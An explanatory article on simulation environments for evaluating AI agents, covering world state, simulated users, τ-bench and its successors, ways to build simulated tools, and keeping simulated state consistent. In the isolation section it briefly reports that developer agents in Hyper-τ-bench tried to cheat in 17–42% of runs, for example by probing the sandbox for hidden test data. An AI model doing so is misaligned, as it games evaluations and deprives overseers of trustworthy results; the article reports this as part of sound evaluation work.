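# Simulation environments for testing AI agents: state tracking, simulated users and simulated tools

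## The parts of a simulation environment

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to look up a record, send a message, issue a refund or run code. A simulation environment is an artificial world in which developers can run an agent before giving it access to real customers and data. They use it to find out how often the agent finishes its work and what damage it does when it fails.

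The agent under test is the language model together with its instructions and tools. The developers build a world state, which is everything in the simulated world that a tool can read or change at a given moment, such as order records, account balances and files. They also supply a simulated user, usually a second language model, which plays the person the agent serves. The simulated user follows private instructions, called the user blueprint, which describe who this person is, what they want, what they know and when they may say it.

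These parts run in a loop. The simulated user sends a message, and the agent either replies or calls a tool. A tool call reads or changes the world state and returns a result, and the agent again chooses whether to reply or call a tool. A reply goes to the simulated user, which writes the next message. The loop continues until the user ends the conversation or the run reaches its length limit. One complete run of one task is called an episode, and the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and state changes is called the trajectory.

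### One return, step by step

In an invented example, Ruth Adler has bought a kettle and a lamp from an online shop in a single order, number 5012, which arrived on 5 May. It is now 12 May. According to her blueprint, she wants to return the lamp because it is too dim, wants to keep the kettle, and knows her e-mail address but not her order number. The shop's agent has a written policy that requires it to identify the customer before opening an order and to get an explicit yes before changing anything. Under the same policy, the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, allows one return per order, and refunds the card used for payment.

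| Step | What happens | What the agent receives | Change in the world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer opens the episode | A message: the lamp is too dim and she wants to send it back | None |
| 2 | The agent asks for the e-mail address on the account | A message with the address | None |
| 3 | The agent calls `find_customer(email)` | Customer C17, Ruth Adler, one order: 5012 | None |
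| 4 | The agent calls `get_order("5012")` | Delivered 5 May; kettle K1, $40; lamp L1, $25; paid by card | None |
| 5 | The agent names the lamp, the $25 refund and the one-return rule, and asks for a yes | A message: yes, only the lamp | None |
| 6 | The agent calls `return_items("5012", ["L1"], "card")` | Return accepted, refund $25 | Status: delivered → return requested. Items in return: none → L1. Refund due: $0 → $25 |
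| 7 | The agent confirms the return and the amount | Thanks, and a signal that the conversation is over | None; the episode ends |

Only step 6 touches the shop's records. The other six steps decide whether that one call is the right one.

### Why a fixed list of questions fails

A conventional test of a language model is a list of questions with an answer key. This works because the model's answer to one question does not change the next. In the return task, the agent's actions affect later steps. Suppose that at step 6 the agent mistakenly sends both item numbers, K1 and L1. The return now includes the kettle, the refund due is $65, and the customer's next message is a complaint. The agent has to repair its mistake, but a second return call would be blocked because the shop allows only one per order. A list prepared in advance would still have the customer thanking the agent at step 7.

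Agents can also fail a scripted test without doing anything wrong. If an agent reasonably asks for the order number at step 2, the scripted reply may give an e-mail address instead. In principle, a tester could write a script for every branch. But even for one customer and one lamp, with only four meaningfully different moves at each of ten turns, this would take 4¹⁰ scripts, or a little over a million.

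Fixed tests are still useful for a narrower purpose. A developer can cut off a recorded conversation after step 5, give it to the agent and check its next call. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it tests only one decision, in a history that another agent produced. Human testers can respond to whatever the agent does, but they are expensive, hard to scale and hard to keep consistent. *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (Karthikeyan, 2025) gives these drawbacks as reasons for building a simulated restaurant guest.

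Researchers on spoken dialogue systems had the same problem twenty years ago, when they wanted systems to learn good conversational strategies by trial and error. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) argued that the space of dialogue states and strategies is too large to explore in practice without a simulated user. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three generations of simulated users since then: programs that follow rules and an agenda, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and now language models that play a persona.

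### State, transition and observation

Designers of these environments borrow their vocabulary from the mathematics of sequential decisions. A **state** is the complete condition of the world at one moment. Just before step 6, the state of order 5012 is: delivered, nothing in return, no refund due. A **state transition** is the step from one state to the next when somebody acts, and the environment needs a rule that fixes it:

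T(s, a) = (s′, o)

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, s′ is the state afterwards and o is the **observation**, the information the agent gets back. At step 6, a is the return call, s′ is the order with the lamp in return and $25 due, and o is the short reply that the shop has accepted the return. The same rule covers lookups such as `get_order`, where s′ equals s and only o is new.

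The state is **partly observed** because the agent never receives s itself. Ruth's opening message is consistent with many states. The lamp may have arrived last week, or in January and so outside the 30 days, or she may have already sent it back. The agent can find out which is true only by acting, as it does in steps 2 to 4. It also has to base each action on everything it has seen so far, not just the latest observation. The call at step 6, for example, needs the item number from step 4 and the permission from step 5. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

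The customer also has a partial view, since she sees messages but not tool calls. If the agent skipped step 6 and told her the refund was on its way, she would still thank it. A test that checked only the conversation would count this as a success.

### τ-bench, the standard pattern

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) turned this arrangement into a benchmark that later work still follows. It came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In τ-bench, the agent has to get the information it needs through a conversation, whereas the earlier tool-use benchmarks discussed in the paper put it all in one opening instruction.

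*τ-bench* has four components. The first is a database, stored as JSON files, which the agent can reach only through tools written as Python functions. The ICLR version (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail domain with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of the retail tools write to the database and eight do not. The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The same tool call on the same database always gives the same result.

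The second component is a written policy. The tools enforce some of its rules, such as by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. They don't check others, so the agent has to apply those correctly itself. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags. An agent that has misread the policy will book the wrong number without any warning.

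The third part is a private instruction for the simulated user. In the original experiments, the language model GPT-4 played the customer. It received this instruction and the conversation so far, but could not see the agent's tool calls. One retail customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her instruction says that in this case she prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts.

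Finally, the benchmark checks the database when the episode is over. Each task comes with the changes that a correct agent would make, and the score is a product of two factors, each either 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. For Mei Davis, the only permitted database change is the return of the bottle, and the agent's replies must include both 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up any information and word its messages in any way.

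That freedom is useful because the language model behind the customer words its messages differently on every run. Yao and colleagues use this variation by repeating each task and reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. But the check depends on each task having exactly one correct final database, which takes work to guarantee. Ruth Adler has one card, but if she had two and the blueprint didn't state a preference, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, and a faultless agent would fail some of them. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and inspected every task with a low or zero success rate.

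They also concede that a score of 1 does not prove that the agent behaved well. In the shop episode, an agent that skipped step 5 and returned the lamp without asking would have broken the policy but still produced the same final database as the one in the table.

This pattern is still used in benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026), which pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that calls executable tools over fixed data. The 2024 release of τ-bench is no longer a good starting point, because its maintainers mark the code as outdated, according to a wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. *τ²-Bench* followed in June 2025 and gave the simulated user tools of its own. The current version is τ³-bench, which Sierra released on 18 March 2026. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, lists live voice conversations, a banking domain in which the agent must find its rules among 698 documents, and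 corrections to the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. The downloadable copy on Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) contains 375 tasks across the four domains.

A still newer member of the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), instead tests how well a developer agent can build a customer-service agent from a business's records. It scores the resulting agent on hidden tasks in the style of τ-bench.

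### What the environment has to get right

Ruth's return went smoothly because everything in the simulation worked correctly. An environment must meet several requirements for a builder to learn from an episode like this, and the first is a consistent state. After step 6, every tool that uses order 5012 must show that the lamp is being returned and $25 is due. If one of them still reports the order as delivered, the agent may start the return again, and the trajectory will contain an error that the environment caused.

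The tools' replies must also be believable, with the fields, formats and clutter of the shop's real order system. Yao and colleagues kept their database and rules as simple as they could so that the parts would be logically consistent, but a builder who does the same should expect the test to be easier than the real job. Real systems also fail. For example, the refund might go through at step 6 while the reply times out, leaving the agent to decide whether to try again. Shi and colleagues build this fault into some of their tasks. *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* reports that, across thousands of simulated scenarios, the reliability of the environment was the dominant factor in whether agents succeeded.

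Time is another part of the environment. In one τ-bench airline episode, the policy gives the current time as 15:00 on 15 May and forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. The customer booked at 18:00 the day before, so the agent has three hours left to cancel. But the current time is a fixed line in the agent's instructions, so the deadline never gets closer, however long the conversation lasts.

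The simulated user has to behave like the people it represents. If Ruth gave her order number, the item number and her consent in the first message, steps 2 to 5 would be trivial, and real callers rarely do that. In Sierra's voice tests, for example, the simulated callers interrupt once they have heard enough.

Isolation must keep the refund call from reaching a real payment provider and the agent from reaching the answer key. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, which describes the agent-building benchmark, reports that developer agents tried to cheat at least once in 17 to 42% of runs, for example by probing the sandbox for the hidden test data, but never succeeded.

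The score also has to be sound, and comparing two databases does not guarantee that. *J-tau* (October 2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, finds that despite revisions, the original benchmark still contains tasks without a single fixed correct outcome and tasks that no agent can solve, on which even an agent that follows every rule scores zero.

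## Choosing how to build the simulated tools

Ruth Adler's agent called three tools, and each call needed a reply. A test builder can supply these replies in four ways: run the real software in a sealed container, write a coded tool (ordinary program code backed by a database), play back replies recorded from the real system, or have a language model imitate the tool. These methods differ greatly in cost, and each fails in a different way.

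### Real software in a sealed container

A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and isolates it from the rest of the computer. The builder installs the shop's actual order system in one, loads it with test data and connects the agent's tools to it. When the agent calls `return_items`, the system runs the same code as it would for a customer, so the checks, error messages and changes to the records are real. After the episode, the builder discards the container and starts a fresh copy.

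This works well for software that the builder can obtain and run, such as a terminal, a code interpreter or an open-source database. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a large set-up of this kind for recording how real environments respond. It has containers for code and tool calls, terminal sessions that keep their state, and virtual machines running Ubuntu, macOS and Android. All this takes computing power. Zhang (2026) reports in *MIRAGE* that a real service uses about 2 GB of memory, ten times as much as a stand-in driven by a language model.

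Many tools cannot go into a container because they belong to another company and run on its computers. The builder can call them through test accounts. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthTools* that this means dealing with access keys, usage quotas, rate limits and interfaces that change or disappear. In the real-tool runs in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the Python interpreter ran in a sandbox and the file tool could open only approved files, but the DuckDuckGo searches went to the live web, where results may change.

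Real systems also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The Qwen Team had to discard recordings in which a CAPTCHA, an HTTP error or a missing file had broken the link between an action and its result.

### Coded tools with a database

The tools in τ-bench are written in code. A coded `return_items` would look up the order, check that it has arrived and has no earlier return, check that each item number belongs to it, record the change and send back a short confirmation. Each call costs almost nothing and gives a repeatable result.

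Writing the code takes the most work, because somebody has to find out the real system's rules and program each one. The test will leave out any rule they miss. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that τ-bench's airline and retail tools are synthetic and may behave quite differently from real systems.

MCP-Persona tests agents in personal and office applications such as Lark, Slack and Instagram, which depend on private accounts. Wang and colleagues connected to the real services through test accounts and made calls they knew were valid. A language model then made these calls invalid by using the wrong data type, leaving out a field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory settings. The real services answered both the valid and invalid calls, and a model used the recorded answers to write a Python program for each tool, with the checks and error messages they revealed.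 These are still coded tools, since ordinary code decides every reply during a test, but nobody had to program the rules by hand.

### Recorded replies

In this method, the builder records requests to the real system and its replies. During the test, a replay program finds the recorded request closest to the agent's call and returns the reply to that request, often in less than a millisecond. The builder does not need to understand the system's rules, and the replies have all the fields and clutter of real ones.

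Recorded replies can be wrong when an agent acts differently from the one that was recorded. Suppose a tester records Ruth's episode and uses it to test another agent. If this agent returns both the kettle and the lamp, the closest recording is the return of the lamp alone, so the reply gives a refund of $25 instead of $65. If the agent then looks up the order again, a simple replay program will still report it as delivered, because the program keeps no state. When no recording matches, such programs return a default error or an empty reply.

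Zhang gives an example from Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop whose payment service declines charges above $100. The replay program approved a charge of $100.01 because it had never recorded a refusal. Replay is therefore safest for tools that look up information that does not change, or for tests that check only the agent's next call.

### How a language model imitates a tool

With a model-imitated tool, a language model reads the tool's description and writes what the tool might return. Developers don't need the real software or a program for each rule, so it is easy to create many tools. For example, Castellani and colleagues generated and checked 73,883 of them across 100 fields.

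The better systems split the work into steps. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets an agent rehearse its calls before making them for real. For example, an agent might call `return_items("5012", ["lamp"], "card")`, using the word "lamp" where the shop expects the item number L1.

The system first uses ordinary code to check the call against the tool's formal description. The tool must exist, every required argument must be present, and each argument must have the right type and fall within any stated range. "lamp" passes this check because an item number is also text. A language model then looks for errors that the formal description cannot express. For example, a stock-price tool may accept any text, but its documentation asks for a ticker such as AAPL, so "Apple Inc." is wrong. If either check fails, the agent receives an error message and the call has no effect.

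Zhang and colleagues tested this stage with three language models as the checker. The system caught every structural error and never rejected a correct call, but it caught only 63 to 71% of errors in meaning, like the one in the lamp call. About a third of calls with errors like this would get through and receive a normal confirmation.

When a call passes, the model writes a reply based on the tool's description and the current state. Given the correct item number, it would confirm the $25 refund, because order 5012 has arrived and has no earlier return. In SynthTools, if the stored information covers the request, the model has to work out the reply from that information, for example by refusing a seat on a full flight. Otherwise, it makes up a realistic answer in the right format.

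Finally, the system records the effect. Gecko keeps its state as a short text that a language model updates after each call. If the text is "apples in cart: 3" and the last reply confirmed that one apple was removed, the model changes the text to "apples in cart: 2". Later replies depend on this text, so a mistake in it can spread through the rest of the episode. This problem is called state drift.

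It is tempting to put all of these steps into a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and it performed substantially worse.

### From ToolEmu to language world models

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced an early version of this approach, ToolEmu, in 2023 to find risky behaviour in agents. Testing for such behaviour with real tools could do real damage, such as emptying a bank account. In ToolEmu, a language model wrote the tools' replies from plain descriptions, so testers could set up a dangerous situation without building the tools.

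Ruan and colleagues had people review the results, but the replies only had to be plausible. As Zhang notes in MIRAGE, the team did not measure how closely the replies matched those of a real service. Plausible replies are enough to show that an agent is willing to take a dangerous step, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will do so with the real tool, which may reply quite differently.

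Later systems used imitation to train agents. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Simia. Its language model receives the tool descriptions, the business rules, the episode history and one sample trajectory, but has no access to the environment's data. When an agent requests the profile of a customer who is missing from the sample, the model reuses what it can from earlier replies and invents plausible values for the remaining fields.

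This worked well for training. After practising on simulated trajectories, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved its average score on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench from 36.9% to 58.9%. That benchmark has coded tools, so what the agent learned carried over to tools with fixed behaviour. But invented data that is harmless in training can invalidate a test. An agent can learn to look up a customer's address even if the address is made up, but a test of whether it sends a parcel to the right place needs an address that stays the same.

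Simia relied on general-purpose language models, whereas a language world model is trained specifically to predict an environment's next reply from the history and the agent's latest action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* presents two such models, trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories in seven kinds of environment, including tool calls, terminals and phone screens. They still need a detailed starting state, such as a list of the installed programs and files. The Qwen Team found that without one, the simulation became less faithful and less useful for training.

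### Testing an imitation against the real tool

One way to test a simulated tool is to send the same call to it and to the real tool, but the simulated tool may reject the call simply because its database lacks a record that the real service had. To address this in MCP-Persona, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded and half failed. For each call, they inferred Lark's state beforehand, loaded that state into the simulated tool and replayed the call. A language model judged whether each reply was a success, because real services sometimes report success at the top of a reply and put an error code further down.

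They tested their coded tools, based on real calls, against a plain baseline that had only the documentation to go on.

| Basis of the simulated tool | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour of the real service | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 93.8% |
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 53.3% |

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the calls accepted by the simulated tool that Lark also accepted. Recall is the share of the calls accepted by Lark that the simulated tool accepted too. The baseline accepted 12 valid and 8 invalid calls, so its precision was 12/20, or 60%, and its recall was 12/25, or 48%:

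F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.48 / (0.60 + 0.48) = 53.3%

A coin toss would score about 50% on these calls, so the documentation alone was almost useless for predicting what Lark would accept. This comparison measures the value of real examples, though, and does not settle whether code is better than having a model imitate the tools live. It also covers just 50 calls to one application. A builder who repeats it should keep the test calls separate from the ones used to write the tools.

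Castellani and colleagues tested live imitation more directly, using 20 coded tools from another benchmark, ACEBench. Their language model started from the same data as the code and matched it on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the user's login or the arguments first. The result is encouraging, but these tools are simpler than a commercial service with years of undocumented rules.

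Agreement on whether a call succeeds says little about the content of the reply. For this, the Qwen Team built a benchmark of 2,170 replies from real environments. A judge model sees the real reply next to the predicted one and gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

- **Format:** whether the reply has the structure that this kind of environment uses.
- **Factuality:** whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct.
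- **Consistency:** whether the reply agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** whether its style and values resemble those of the real environment.
- **Quality:** whether it is complete without being too long.

The judge requires an exact match for some values, such as the result of a calculation, but a timestamp only needs to be valid.

The larger of the team's two models averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 at 58.25. It scored 68.49 on software engineering but only 37.82 on web search, which was still the best search score of any model tested. The judges also agreed that factuality was the weakest dimension. Builders should therefore be wary of imitating tools that mainly supply facts. For example, an imitated search engine can return a well-formatted page of results that do not exist.

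Zhang compared imitation with recorded replies in 110 test scenarios. The scenarios involved microservices, the small programs that work together behind a web shop, rather than tools for AI agents. A scenario counted as a success if the status codes, the reply structure and the values the calling program reads all matched those of the real service.

| Method | Scenarios reproduced, on average |
|---|---|
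| Language model with the service's source code | 93% |
| Language model without the source code | 18% |
| Adapted recordings, with real reply contents | 7% |
| Simple replay | 0% |

Replay did poorly partly because of how the test was set up. For two of the three web systems, the recordings left out the contents of the replies, and Zhang deliberately chose many scenarios absent from the recorded traffic. Replay should do much better when a test repeats calls that are in the recordings.

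The 93% score also has limited practical use, because a builder who has a service's source code can often run the real service instead of simulating it. For another company's tool, 18% is the more relevant figure. Providing one sample reply for each type of request raised that score to 40%. Stronger models made little difference, as two of them together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed.

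### Typical errors

One common error is an invented constraint, where the simulated tool rejects a valid call because of a rule the real service does not have. In the Lark test, the documentation-only version rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. In Ruth's case, a language model trained on text about many shops might refuse her return because nobody mentioned the original packaging. The agent would then fail the task or waste several turns asking about the packaging.

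The opposite error is to accept a call that the real service would reject, which happened with 8 of the 25 invalid Lark calls. Wang and colleagues consider this error the most harmful. In the shop example, a helpful language model can easily guess that "lamp" means item L1 and confirm the return. The agent then passes the test, although the real shop would return an error.

A simulated tool may correctly reject a call but return a generic error message. The documentation-only tools often gave standard messages where Lark returns specific codes. If the shop reports that order 5012 contains no item called "lamp", the agent can look up the item number. If it returns only "invalid request", the agent has to guess what went wrong, so the test may underestimate its ability to recover.

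### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | Main cost | Strength | Main weakness | Good uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in a container | Installing and running the software and its databases | Follows the software's actual rules | Unavailable for many outside services; can break down | Terminals, code and software the builder can run |
| Coded tool | Finding out and programming the rules | Keeps exact records and gives repeatable replies | Lacks any rule its author missed | Orders, bookings and accounts |
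| Recorded replies | Collecting recordings from the real system | Gives fast replies in the real format | Cannot handle new calls or follow changes | Fixed lookups and tests of a single step |
| Model-imitated tool | A model call for every reply, and checks against the real tool | Can answer calls nobody planned for | Invents facts and rules; accepts bad calls | Early exploration and free-text replies |

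A single environment can use several of these methods, even within one tool. For Ruth's shop, code should check the arguments and control the order records, because a mistake there changes the score. It can also return error messages copied from the real system. A language model can write the parts that have no fixed answer, such as a courier's reply to a question, with a few real examples in its prompt. With this design, the code would search order 5012 for an item numbered "lamp", find nothing and return the shop's own error, so the language model could not accept the invalid item number.

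Automatic checks can also remove tools that a model imitates badly. In SynthTools, a second language model judged the replies to test calls, and the system dropped about one in seven of the generated tools.

Combining methods also saves time and money. In Zhang's tests, each model-written reply took roughly 1.5 to 3 seconds, and a full set of tests cost between $0.16 and $0.82 per service, depending on the model. He suggests using fixed replies for simple services and a language model for complicated ones. If three out of ten services need a language model, using the cheaper one would cost $0.48 for all ten.

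Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental simulator with this kind of mixed design. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the simulator intercepts calls to the tools that the builder has listed in its settings. It first looks for a fixed reply that the builder has set, which may be a deliberate failure. If there is none, a language model can write the reply from the tool's description and a list of the records created so far, so a request for an order that was never created should produce a "not found" error. Any tool left off the list runs for real, so omitting `return_items` could send out an actual refund.

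## Keeping the simulated world consistent

Simulated tools that work well alone can still contradict one another. Whether they do depends on where the builder keeps the world state and how each tool call changes it.

### The state model

The rule T(s, a) = (s′, o) gave the new state and the agent's observation together. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of how well language models imitate tools, split it into two functions:

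s′ = T(s, a; ξ)

o = O(s, a; ξ)

T now gives only the new state, and the observation function O gives the reply. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for anything the tool's code reads that is not in the stored state or the call, such as the current time.

Once ξ is fixed, the same call in the same state always has the same result. A builder should therefore set the clock and any random numbers at the start of an episode and record them. Otherwise, two runs with identical calls will end with different timestamps, and comparing their databases will show differences that the agent did not cause.

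Because the two functions are separate, a simulator can get o exactly right and still store the wrong s′.

### One refund, five changes

Suppose Ruth's lamp reaches the warehouse on 20 May and an agent calls `issue_refund("5012", "L1")`. The reply is a single line confirming a $25 refund to her card, but the call has to update the order, the payment, the stock and the refund log together.

| Record | Before | After | What a later call reveals if this change is lost |
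|---|---|---|---|
| Order 5012, status | Return requested | Returned | The return is still open, so the agent tells Ruth to keep waiting |
| Order 5012, refund due | $25 | $0 | The shop still owes $25, so the next agent pays it again |
| Card payment, amount refunded | $0 | $25 | Ruth asks about her money, and the agent finds no refund on the card |
| Lamp L1, number in stock | 0 | 1 | The agent tells another customer that the lamp is sold out |
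| Refund log | No entry | R88: order 5012, $25, 20 May, 10:42 | An agent checking for earlier refunds finds none |

The agent gets the same one-line reply in every case. The mistake appears only when a later call, perhaps many turns later, reads data that should have changed, and it can then look like the agent's fault. An agent that reads "refund due: $25" and pays it acts sensibly on what the tools reported, but the final database will show a double refund and the agent will fail the task.

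### Stored and inferred states

A stored state sits in a database or file, and every tool reads the current values from it. The alternative is to give a language model the history of the episode and let it work out what must be true now. Liu and colleagues write the history before call t as

h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The simulator can only have a belief, Pr(s | h), the probability of each possible state s given the history h. It has to reconstruct the present state, predict the effect of the new call and write a reply, all at once. In the shop, it would have to account for the lamp that Ruth's refund put back on the shelf, although the reply never mentioned stock. If nobody had asked about lamps before, the history would not show how many were in stock before the refund.

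Each reply then becomes part of the history for the next one, which can cause state drift. A stored state can also drift if a language model writes the updates, as in Gecko.

Even a small error rate adds up. If each of 20 updates is right with an independent probability of 0.95, the chance that all are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an episode has 20 state updates and each is independently correct 95% of the time, 64% of episodes contain at least one wrong update. With 99% accuracy per update, 18% still do, and keeping 95% of episodes free of errors requires an accuracy of about 99.7%. Real errors are not independent. If they all come from one poorly simulated tool, episodes that never use it have no errors, and more than 36% of episodes may be error-free. But one wrong record can also cause errors in every later update that depends on it.

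Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, made a similar calculation from measured errors. They gave GPT-4 the current state of a text game and a player's action and asked for the next state. When the state had to change, GPT-4's best accuracy was 59.9%. At that rate, less than 1% of games would still be correct after ten steps. GPT-4 is now old, but a 2026 survey, *World Models*, still lists compounding errors over long runs as a weakness of simulators based on language models.

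### Hidden dependencies between tools

A shared state also lets one tool affect another in ways that the user's request does not mention. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is an Apple benchmark built around such dependencies. It has 34 tools for a simulated phone. Of its 1,032 test scenarios, 192 depend on a setting that the agent may have to change.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off. The agent finds the contact and calls `send_message`, which returns a connection error. It must work out that `set_cellular_service` can fix this, turn the service on and send the message again. In a harder version, low battery mode prevents the agent from turning on mobile service. The agent must turn that mode off, then turn on the service and resend the message. Lu and colleagues found that models often failed to keep track of what they still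 had to fix and repeated the same errors.

These scenarios need a real state that all the tools share. If a language model wrote each tool's reply separately, `send_message` might succeed because messages usually do, even when the state should make it fail.

In the tests, some models made the calls to switch on the mobile service and send the message in parallel. On a real phone, the result might depend on which call finished first. When ToolSandbox detects such a conflict, it always runs the calls in the harmful order. This lowered the scores of some of the larger models of the time. GPT-4 scored 69.2 on these scenarios and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. Always using the harmful order makes the test repeatable and exposes careless calls, but it exaggerates how often they would fail in practice.

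### Rules, atomic updates, snapshots and resets

A builder who stores the state still has to look after it. The first job is to write down the rules that must hold after every call, which programmers call invariants. For the shop, they could be:

- The refund due plus the refund already paid equals the price of the items in the return.
- The log entries for an order add up to the amount refunded on its payment.
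- An order with nothing left to refund has no open return.
- The lamps in stock and the lamps with customers add up to the number the shop bought.

Losing any one of the five changes in Ruth's refund breaks at least one of these rules. For example, if the second change is lost, the $25 due and the $25 paid add up to $50 for a $25 lamp. But the rules only compare parts of the state with each other. If the refund call returns a confirmation but changes nothing, every rule still holds, so the builder also needs tests that check the state after a known call.

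A database can enforce some rules itself. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 1,000 coded environments, each of which stores its records in SQLite, a small database program. Keys and constraints in the database block some invalid changes, such as adding a log entry for an order that does not exist. Rules that depend on totals from several tables usually need extra code.

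The second job is to make each update atomic, so either all of its changes happen or none do. The refund code opens a database transaction, makes the five changes, checks the rules and only then commits the result. If the stock update fails, the database undoes the other changes and the agent receives an error. A tester who wants to study half-finished refunds can still create them deliberately.

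A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at a given moment. ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of every tool database and the dialogue at each turn. If an episode ends with two refunds instead of one, a developer can find the first wrong snapshot and see which call caused the error. Developers can also restart an episode just before a difficult decision and try several agents from there. For a faithful restart, the snapshot must include the clock, the random seed, the counters that number new records and the simulated user's memory.

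A reset puts all of this back to the starting point before the next episode. Counters are easy to overlook. If the first run creates refund R88 and the counter is not reset, the same correct actions create R89 in the second run, and an exact comparison marks the agent wrong. A reset cannot restore anything outside the environment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tools, such as weather search, still use outside web services, which makes results harder to reproduce.

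Finally, episodes that run at the same time need separate states. Suppose two agents attempt Ruth's return in one shared database. The first succeeds, but the second fails because a return is already open and the shop allows only one. Giving each episode its own copy of the database prevents this. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran 1,024 isolated copies at each training step.

Stored states and ordinary code can still fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that their generated environments sometimes time out or fail to complete an update. Their scoring therefore records environment errors as a separate outcome, so that these need not count against the agent. Hand-built environments would benefit from the same label.

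### How well language models update a state

All of this work would be unnecessary if a language model could keep the records correctly by itself. *EnvSimBench* tests one step of that job. Liu and colleagues ran an agent in 191 coded environments, executed its tool calls as ordinary code and recorded the state before and after each call. They then chose 400 of these calls from 167 environments. Examples include blocking dates in a booking calendar and checking a one-time password.

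For each call, the model under test receives the complete state beforehand, the call and the tool's source code. It must return the reply and a list of changes. A program applies these changes to the old state and compares the result with the true one. There are two scores:

- **Feedback match:** the reply is exactly the same as the real tool's reply.
- **State match:** the state after the predicted changes is exactly the same as the real state.

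These conditions make the task easier for the model, because it does not have to infer the state or guess the tool's rules, and a mistake in one sample never affects the next.

The table shows the percentages for feedback match, then state match, for seven models answering without extended reasoning. The first group contains 20 calls that fail and 80 that succeed without changing anything.

| Model | No change (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All 400 |
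|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 22 | 76.5 / 8.5 | 26 / 4 | 72.5 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 83 / 100 | 84 / 46 | 65 / 17 | 42 / 24 | 69 / 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 17.5 | 74 / 26 | 74.5 / 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78 / 100 | 96 / 48 | 68 / 17.5 | 68 / 18 | 74 / 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 99 | 10 / 40 | 12.5 / 12 | 12 / 16 | 25.5 / 37.8 |
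| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 / 99 | 32 / 50 | 22 / 16 | 8 / 22 | 33 / 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77 / 100 | 94 / 44 | 81.5 / 14 | 70 / 28 | 80.5 / 41 |

When nothing should change, state match is 97 to 100%, even in the smaller subgroups. The best model reaches only 50% when one or two changes are required and 17.5% when three to six are. Because a quarter of the samples require no change, the overall scores of around 40% overstate how well models track changes.

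Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. It shows the fall more clearly:

| Changes required | State match, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 4 | 11–19% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 6 | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 8–12 | 0–10% |

Ruth's refund requires five changes. On calls of that size in the original benchmark, four of the models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave exactly the right reply in 73 to 90% of the cases where they got the state wrong, so an agent would have no sign of the error.

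Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering, made surprisingly little difference. Each cell in the next table gives the figure without extended reasoning, then the figure with it.

| Model | State match, 300 calls that change something | State match, all 400 | Feedback match, all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10.0 → 19.0 | 32.5 → 39.0 | 72.5 → 69.0 |
| Qwen | 23.0 → 24.7 | 42.3 → 43.5 | 69.0 → 72.3 |
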